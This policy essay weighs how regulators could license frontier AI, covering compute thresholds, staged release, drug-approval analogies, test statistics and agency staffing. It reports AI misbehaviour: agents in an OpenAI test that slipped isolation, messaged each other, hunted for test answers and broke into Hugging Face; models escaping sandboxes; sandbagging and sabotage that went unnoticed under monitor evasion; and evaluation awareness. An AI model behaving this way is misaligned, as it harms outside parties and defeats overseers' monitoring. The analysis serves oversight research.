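I think a regulator deciding whether to permit training should ask only for things a company can show in advance, such as its protection against theft, the isolation of its training environment, and the results that would make it stop. Similarly, a nuclear regulator can grant a construction permit while some safety questions remain open.

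#### Computing thresholds

The regulator also has to decide which training runs need permission. Most proposals set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, such as 10^25 in the EU's AI Act or 10^26 in several American bills. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and a regulator can roughly check it against the company's chips and electricity use.

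The amount of computation used in training is still a crude measure of danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 10^25, and so stay under an American threshold of 10^26. Meanwhile, a huge model that only forecasts the weather might need a permit.

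"Effective compute" is meant to account for better methods by counting how much computation older methods would have needed. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. Over a tenfold increase, OpenAI would have tested three times and the other two companies once each. But each company has to estimate its own efficiency gains, and outsiders would find those estimates hard to check.

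OpenAI has since suggested measuring what the model learned. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other evaluations. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

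Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. InfoCom also reports that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. For now, computation seems the better way to decide who must apply for permission, as long as the regulator can add other dangerous projects, but it is a poor way to decide whose application to approve.

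### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another. Some then searched outside systems for answers to their test questions, broke into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The company found the problem through its security monitoring on 19 July, about eight days after the break-in began.

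Requiring permission before release would not have prevented this harm, because OpenAI had no plan to release the model. Requiring it before internal use might not have prevented it either, since the harm happened during testing. OpenAI had also left off many of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. A regulator that wants to know about dangerous capabilities would often ask for this kind of test, so it would also need to set safety conditions for the tests.

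A safety case written before training might not have helped much either. It would probably have relied on the isolated test environment, which OpenAI had checked, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about.

A checkpoint in June looks more promising. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. If OpenAI had needed to explain every such event before going on, these warnings would have counted against continuing, provided they reached whoever wrote the safety case. They might not have, since the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know how important the messages were.

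OpenAI estimated in hindsight that a monitoring system like the one it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is the company's own, although METR (2026) and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour. If the estimate is right, a simple rule requiring such monitoring during tests could have done more good than a long argument about the model's intentions.

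### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI described turning this documentation into a full safety case as an aspiration, and acknowledged that it is difficult to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor.

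The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the training run must stop. They would store records of the agents' actions where nobody could alter them. A serious alert would pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply when staff or customers use the finished model.

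In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's risk assessments to models it had released, but to models it used internally only "in some cases". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also said that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

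These reviews resemble the gates in affirmative safety, except that OpenAI judges its own evidence. It does sometimes decide against a release, as it did in September when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. That model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often went ahead without asking. But thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Altman treated the cancellation as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

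### Provisional approval in medicine

Drug trials widen access in stages, but regulators can also let a company start selling a drug before it has collected all the evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can qualify by showing, for example, that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, if that makes it reasonably likely that patients will benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

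Companies often finish these trials late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found 104 drug applications with incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of them had passed their original completion date. In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years after approval, only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better.

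Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Results from a larger trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but the company contested its removal, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Once a product is on sale, its maker earns money during every delay, and the regulator has to act to remove it. In late 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and made withdrawal faster.

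A provisional licence for AI could expire on a fixed date unless the company had supplied the missing evidence. This would give the company a reason to finish its tests on time, and the licence would not continue just because a short-staffed regulator had failed to act.

Emergency authorisation sets a lower standard for a limited period. During a declared emergency, the FDA can allow a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and there is no adequate alternative. For COVID-19 vaccines, it asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, instead of the usual six months or more. It also authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020, but revoked the authorisation in June after new evidence indicated that the drug no longer met the standard.

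An AI regulator might similarly give hospitals and power companies early access to a model that finds flaws in software, if attackers were about to get one just as good. But the law would need a narrow definition of an emergency, or a company could claim an emergency whenever a competitor was ahead.

### Regulatory sandboxes in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of AI systems. A company agrees on a plan with the authority, then develops or tests its system for a limited time, sometimes in real conditions. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

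A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but it must still pay for damage it causes to other people. At the end it receives a report it can use as evidence that it complies with the law. The company must still meet the Act's ordinary requirements, because the report is not an approval.

Sandboxes could help a regulator learn about a technology before having to judge it. However, the Act gives small companies priority, and a national authority that supervises a start-up's recruitment software will learn little about frontier models. A sandbox for frontier AI would need much better security and officials who could tell whether an experiment was going wrong.

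### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

The more a regulator can learn and correct after release, the less certain it needs to be beforehand. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model. In the model, a new product is either good or bad for society, and q is the probability that it is good. The company pays for tests before release, and each result moves q up or down. After release, people keep learning about the product at no direct cost, but a bad product does damage for as long as it stays on sale.

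The best policy for society uses three cutoffs, with s ≤ z ≤ S:

- During testing, abandon the product if q falls to s, release it if q rises to S, and otherwise keep testing.
- After release, withdraw the product if q falls to z.

In this model, an unregulated company would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. A regulator can set S and z, but the company still decides when to give up testing. Liability changes that decision by making the company pay for each day a bad product is on sale.

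The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If the company captures all the benefit, making it liable for all the damage is enough, and no approval is needed. If others get a small share, the regulator should set S and z at the best levels for society and add some liability. Otherwise the company would spend too long testing a poor product in the hope of good news. If others get a large share, the company has too little reason to keep testing, so the regulator should drop liability and be somewhat more lenient about both approval and withdrawal.

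AI developers might like that last result, since they often argue that their models will benefit everyone. But it assumes that the regulator pursues the public interest, that everyone sees the test results, that withdrawal ends the damage, and that tests cost money but harm nobody. The Hugging Face incident is a counterexample to the last assumption.

The main version of the model also assumes that damage builds up over time. Henry and colleagues find that many of their results still hold if the damage comes from a sudden event instead. But liability would then no longer give the company a reason to withdraw the product, because the harm would already be done. The regulator would therefore have to order the withdrawal.

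How much risk a regulator should accept depends heavily on the timing of harm. With a benefit of $10 billion and a possible loss of $1 trillion, the earlier approval formula gave a threshold of about 1%. Suppose the loss would build up evenly over ten years, and one year of use would reveal it. The regulator could then withdraw the model after a loss of $100 billion, so the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9%. If the whole loss could happen on the first day, the threshold stays at 1%.

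Withdrawing approval can also be expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo, and work out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision. Such a promise would be risky for frontier AI, because people may discover a model's dangerous abilities long after its release. A regulator would do better to limit how heavily hospitals or banks can rely on a model while its approval is provisional.

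### Restricted releases in 2026

AI companies have started to release some models in stages themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations, with wider access planned within days, and reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI had also required an evaluation of the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend, before more of the company's own staff could use it.

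These releases gave defenders a head start and limited the damage if the companies had misjudged their models. But each company chose its own customers and decided when to expand access. A few days is also too short to learn much from the first users. In a public system, the regulator would set the conditions for each step in advance, and access would not expand until the company met them.

### A possible ladder

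A regulator could adapt these ideas into a ladder like this one. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Step | Users | Tools | Monitoring | Evidence needed for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed testing | 50 testers, some from outside the company | Simulated tools, no internet | All activity; serious alerts stop the test | Outside experts fail to break the isolation, and the company explains every serious alert |
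| 2. Internal use | 1,000 staff | Ordinary work tools, but no control over the model's own training or monitoring | All use of tools | 60 days without an unexplained serious incident |
| 3. Limited release | 10,000 people at vetted organisations | Tools the regulator has approved for each organisation | Full records; serious incidents reported within a day | 90 days of use, attacks by hired experts, and a successful shutdown drill |
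| 4. General release | The public, in growing numbers | Standard tools, with the riskiest ones kept for vetted users | Automatic checks and surprise tests | Renewal every year and after any major change |

The developer with 12 disputed answers about biological weapons might get permission for step 3, with strict filters on biology questions. It could earn some money while it ran the missing retraining test, so an inconclusive result would cost it less than an outright refusal would. If the test went badly, the regulator could return the model to step 2.

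The shutdown drill follows a suggestion by Miotti, who wanted regulators to practise halting training runs and withdrawing models to see how long it took. A company that has never switched off a widely used model may not know which hospitals or airlines depend on it.

A good safety record at one stage is only limited evidence that the next stage will be safe. Suppose 10,000 people each make 20 requests a day for 90 days, and none of the 18 million requests leads to serious harm. If the requests are independent, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate of serious harm is below about 1 in 6 million requests. With 100 million users at the same pace, a rate just below that limit could still mean more than 300 harmful requests a day. People in vetted organisations are also less likely to be would-be terrorists than the general public, so the regulator would need results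 from deliberate attacks on the system as well as from ordinary use.

### Where staging fails

The ladder leaves out published weights because the developer cannot take them back. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations says this could cost as little as $200. A year of safe operation on the developer's servers is therefore little evidence of what will happen after publication. A developer that wanted to publish weights would have to show that the model stayed acceptably safe after skilled people had retrained it to do harm. If that test was inconclusive, the developer would have to keep the weights private.

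Staging also gives little protection against harm that arrives all at once. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, restricting it to 10,000 users would make a pandemic less likely but no less severe. A model might also behave well until it had enough access to do serious damage, and so pass every earlier step, however long each one lasted. For harms like these, the company would have to meet the full standard of proof before the first step at which they could happen.

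Fast monitoring can help when harm unfolds slowly. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The break-in at Hugging Face went on for days, so a rule like this might have stopped most of it. But if a model tells someone how to make a weapon, that person will still have the instructions after the model is paused half an hour later.

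## Can anyone now show that a frontier model is safe?

No developer has published enough evidence to show that its newest model meets a strict safety standard, such as a chance of catastrophe of at most 1 in 100,000. Developers have better evidence for weaker claims, for example that a new model misbehaves less often than the last one.

A developer can argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not attempt it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call these inability, control and alignment arguments. A safety case may need more than one. Showing that a model won't try to escape, for instance, does little to show that a terrorist couldn't misuse it.

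### Is the model too weak to do serious harm?

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is unable to cause harm. If experts cannot get a model to write a working cyberattack however hard they try, the developer doesn't need a filter for cyberattacks, and it doesn't matter whether the model would attempt one.

In 2026 the leading developers could no longer argue that their models were too weak to cause certain harms. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, from September, had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known chemical or biological weapons.

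Anthropic still makes an inability argument for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, a higher threshold it calls CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model still has several weaknesses that limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic also saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. Three weeks earlier, it had made the same judgement about CB-2 "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

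Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In one exercise, expert teams used it for research, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. This objection is serious because a developer that doesn't say beforehand which result would refute its claim can keep finding reasons why the latest result doesn't.

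Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more definite because it concerns whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it said that using the model internally had not doubled that pace. But thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28. If Anthropic had to show that the figure was below 2, this estimate would not be enough, because its range extends above 2. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models.

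A developer can also keep a model weak at certain skills on purpose. During the training of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's claim that this left related skills, such as coding, unaffected. If the method works, it could make the inability argument usable again for a few narrow skills. The method would be harder to use for cyberattack, because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

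### Would safeguards prevent the harm?

Once a model is capable of serious harm, the developer has to show that something would prevent that harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes several layers of protection against cyber misuse. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate classifiers to detect them, and searches past activity for abuse that got through. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reused jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer worked.

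Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Opus 5.5. This is useful, but affirmative safety was meant to require more than a failure to find danger. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the testers tried and how skilled they were. Anthropic has also set its filters to block more than it eventually wants them to, which leaves a wider safety margin while it works to reduce false alarms.

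The filters matter more for Opus 5.5 than for some earlier models. When Anthropic tested models on multi-step computer tasks without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared. A safety case for Opus 5.5 would therefore depend heavily on software outside the model.

The same is true of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with two levels of protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards make it possible to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A safety case for Fable would not cover Mythos, whose safety case would have to rest partly on how well Anthropic vets its customers. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the protection is just as robust. That could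 well be right if the extra requests Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless, but a regulator couldn't tell from the percentage alone.

Safeguards also have to work against the model itself. OpenAI monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It found that Astra controls this text better than Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag (deliberately do badly on tests) without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

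OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it is inclined to do. But a safeguards argument is supposed to hold even if the model is inclined to cause harm, so the results still weaken it. They leave OpenAI relying more on the claim that Astra would not try to cause harm. The company describes alignment as its main protection against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer.

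### Would the model try?

OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. The model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Anthropic tests its models across thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far but acknowledges that the testing "still has limits".

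Another of Anthropic's tests put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Models could solve most of the test's more than 1,800 scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement in a few months, but 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios. The rate should be much lower in ordinary work, where a model seldom has to break out to finish its task, but the test doesn't measure how much lower.

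The most developed alignment argument from either company is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of its eight main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it trained models adversarially, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It judges that each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all share the same weakness. A model that behaved well only in tests could undermine at least two of them.

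If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its other protections would prevent a catastrophe. The argument's headings give no numbers, but suppose "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. Then the chance of misalignment that the protections fail to contain is 0.4%, or 1 in 250. That is 400 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for loss of control. The true chance of catastrophe would be lower, since a misaligned model might never attempt one, but it would have to be lower by a factor of 400 to meet that limit.

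Anthropic concludes overall that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low", having raised its estimate from "very low" after a series of incidents. Outsiders have done little to check this conclusion for Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks, but it was studying whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess alignment.

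### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of dangerous requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some limit, a tester needs enough tests that a model at that limit would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. One failure raises the number of tests needed to about 474,000, and two raise it to about 630,000.

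The developer in the example at the start asked its model 200 questions in three weeks. Even if the model had refused all of them, the developer could have concluded only that the failure rate was probably below 1.5%. Asking 300,000 questions at that pace would take more than 80 years. Automated tests are much faster, but someone has to write 300,000 realistic questions and decide whether each answer is dangerous, and experts in the example could not agree about 12 of the answers.

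OpenAI's set of 54,000 coding tasks is large by comparison. If Astra had passed every one, and the tasks were independent, OpenAI could have claimed a failure rate below about 1 in 18,000 for tasks of that kind. But Astra received some flags, so OpenAI would have to show that they were harmless before claiming even that.

Also, only some failures would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get help with a biological weapon, and one in 100 of those who get it would cause a catastrophe. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per person would mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year. Reducing that chance to 1 in 100,000 would require a failure rate of 1 in a million, and showing this would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The number of would-be attackers and their chance of success are guesses here, and a regulator would have to guess them too.

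### Why the tests may not resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that the model behaves in them as it would in real use. The first assumption is easy to violate. A developer could write 300 questions and have a computer rephrase each one 1,000 times to get 300,000 tests. But if the model treats every version of a question alike, those tests provide no more evidence than the original 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%.

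A worse problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves well whenever it does. Of 300,000 clean tests, only 30,000 then provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the limit rises to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no such evidence. The developer usually won't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

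In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. The same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. In November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

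Some good results are still useful evidence despite evaluation awareness. Opus 5.5 escaped the weakened sandbox about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 did, although it less often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. This is some evidence that escapes fell because of better training and not just because models recognised the test, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic also uses evidence that is harder for a model to game, including records of its staff's real work with the model and methods for reading the model's internal states. The work records are probably the most convincing, but Anthropic can only collect them once its staff are already using the model.

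Developers also use AI models to grade these tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the graders are very similar to the models they assess, so they may share the same blind spots. The paper argues that Anthropic's reassurance goes further than its evidence in places, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Attackers also break the assumptions, because they don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million defeats a model's safeguards. A developer that tries 300,000 random phrasings has about a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker whose software tries 10 million will almost certainly find it, and can then publish it for others to use. For anyone who copies that prompt, the safeguards will fail close to 100% of the time. Good testers search for weaknesses as attackers do, but the rule of three doesn't apply to their results, which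 show how hard the model is to break for people with their skill and budget.

The most important situations may be too rare to appear in any test. If a model misbehaved only when it had a realistic chance to disable its own monitoring, testing it on another million ordinary tasks would not reveal the problem. Anthropic lists related worries among the limitations of its *Risk Report*, including that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

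The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, reached a similar view of the evidence in February. It concluded that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that reliable testing had become harder as more models learned to tell tests from real use. It described a dilemma in which acting early may lead to useless or harmful rules, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. It did not conclude from this evidence that governments should stop development.

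### What have developers promised to show?

Better tests would help only if developers also said what results they would accept. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies to examine whether developers do this.

The team used 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company. It gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, with supporting quotations and reasons. It then weighted the criteria to calculate each company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

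Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This matters more for affirmative safety than the overall scores, because a company can't show that risk is below a limit it has never set. Most companies also scored near zero on plans to look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of protections already in place.

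The scores reflect what companies wrote down, not how well their safety measures work or whether anyone follows them, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The benchmark came from an earlier paper with one of the same authors, and other experts might choose different criteria or weights. Several companies have also revised their frameworks since. But the 54% figure is hard to dismiss as an impossible standard, because it consists entirely of commitments that at least one company had already made.

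### Is the rule a ban under another name?

If nobody can show that a frontier model is safe, a law requiring developers to do so might seem to prohibit frontier models. One reader of Akash's original post raised this objection, and Miotti's admission that experts did not know how to show affirmative safety gives it some support.

The objection assumes that the regulator would choose a standard nobody can meet, and that developers could not improve their evidence fairly soon. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the law. Anthropic's existing documents would probably be enough to show that Opus 5.5 was more likely than not to avoid a catastrophe, but they clearly would not show that the chance of one was below 1 in 100,000. A strict numerical limit would therefore amount to a ban on the most capable new models at present, but not on weaker models, whose developers can still argue that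 the models are incapable of serious harm.

Supporters of affirmative safety can accept that a strict rule would stop some models, and reply that developers should wait because they can't show that those models are safe. This argument needs an independent reason to expect danger. Nobody thinks a new spreadsheet program should stay off the market until 300,000 tests show that it won't cause a catastrophe. Frontier models are different because their developers now say the models can carry out advanced cyberattacks or may be able to help make known weapons. The argument is weaker for harms that no model has come close to causing.

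Supporters must also assume that waiting would produce better evidence, and that other developers would wait too. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that building low-risk advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. She says a government AI project should measure how hard the problem is as it goes along, and keep the option of giving up. Supporters should be willing to say that a temporary wait would become a permanent ban if the problem turned out to be close to impossible.

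Others think developers should have to show only that a model adds little risk to what already exists. If anyone can download a model that gives the same help with weapons, blocking a new one would achieve very little. This standard is also much easier to test, because researchers don't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They can give one group of novices the new model and another group the tools already available, then compare how far each group gets.

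Developers already make much of their safety case by comparing a new model with an earlier one. OpenAI mostly compares Astra with Sol. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that it was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, and presented its alignment argument for Mythos 5.2 as a list of changes from its previous argument. thezvi accepts that frequent releases more or less require this, but worries that a company could dismiss one small change after another until its original argument no longer holds.

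The arithmetic supports that worry. If each model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though no single increase looks alarming. The problem gets worse if companies compare their models with each other's, as Stelling and colleagues found several doing, because each release then raises the baseline for the others. A regulator could avoid this by using a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any frontier model, as Romney's bill would have done.

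Even a fixed baseline helps mainly with misuse. People could try to make weapons before frontier models existed, so a developer can compare the current risk with the earlier one. The risk of a frontier model escaping its developer's control did not exist before, so all of it is added risk. To show that this risk is low, a developer would still need the evidence about safeguards and alignment that it cannot yet supply.

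## Do regulators have the staff and skill to judge a safety case?

No government body yet has both enough specialists to review every frontier release and the legal power to block one in advance. Britain's testing body has tested dozens of models but cannot block any. The European Union's regulator is still hiring staff, and it can restrict a model already on sale.

Suppose an agency receives a safety case for the model with 12 disputed answers about biological weapons. Someone has to read the argument and work out which claims the rest depends on. A biologist has to decide whether two of the answers would save a novice months of work. Engineers have to rerun the company's tests and then do the missing one, retraining the model to stop refusing, which requires access to the weights and a lot of computing power. The agency has to protect both the weights and the 12 answers from spies. It also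 has to meet its deadline, which would be 90 days under Romney's bill.

Outside assessors seldom get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A regulator with the power to demand documents could aim for the higher levels, but only if its staff knew what to ask for.

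### What the AI bodies have now

The UK's AI Security Institute probably has the most experience. Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts using a custom algorithm on a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. The institute has hired people from OpenAI and Google, and has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, far above normal civil service pay. Its funding was about £66 million a year in 2025. But it calls itself a research organisation that informs governments. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and it cannot block a model's release.

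The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has no power to refuse a release, and it has much less money. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for its tasks, while Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts it at $10 million. Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Ordinary federal salaries top out just below $200,000, and a good AI researcher can earn several times that at a leading company. CAISI may not control what it publishes. In June 2026 a senator wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

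The EU AI Office is the only one of the three with legal power over a model, although it doesn't approve models before they go on sale. Its enforcement powers took effect in August, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two units that will do most of the enforcement employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would still leave them well short of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Besides money, the office has trouble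 filling posts, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Older regulators are far larger. Before the government cut jobs in 2025, the FDA's drug centre had more than 5,000 staff and a budget of over $2 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has somewhat under 3,000 staff and a budget of more than $900 million. Both can refuse an application. The comparison is a little unfair because the FDA's drug centre also polices factories and advertising, and the nuclear commission inspects more than 90 working reactors. An AI regulator that only reviewed new models would need far fewer people.

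### How many reviewers would it take?

Large American developers made at least 20 frontier releases between January and late November 2026, by a rough count: 11 by Anthropic, three each by OpenAI and Google, two by xAI and one by Meta. The count treats Fable and Mythos as one model and excludes Chinese developers. It would be lower under a stricter definition of "frontier".

If each reviewer has ten working months a year after leave and training, the number of reviewers needed is

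applications × reviewer-months per application ÷ 10

Nobody knows how many reviewer-months a review needs, so the table shows three possibilities. Six is three people working for two months, enough to check the documents and rerun a few tests. Thirty is ten people working for three months. A hundred would let the agency design its own experiments and retrain the model. The last column assumes that each developer also applies once for a major change to each model.

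| Reviewer-months per application | Reviewers for 20 applications | Reviewers for 40 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 400 |

The EU's safety unit could already manage the lightest reviews. If each review took 30 reviewer-months, 20 applications would occupy nearly everyone in its two enforcement units, and 40 would be too many. Releases also cluster. About six of the 20 came out in September, and reviewing them all within three months would take 60 people, leaving nobody for applications from August or October.

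At $400,000 per reviewer, including computing and overheads, 60 reviewers would cost $24 million a year and 200 would cost $80 million. Obernolte's $100 million therefore looks about right for an agency that does thorough reviews, while CAISI's $15 million would pay for 37 people. These totals are based only on headcount, but reviewers have different skills. An agency with 60 staff might have only two who can examine a model's internal workings, and every application would have to wait for them.

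### Fees, pay and borrowed expertise

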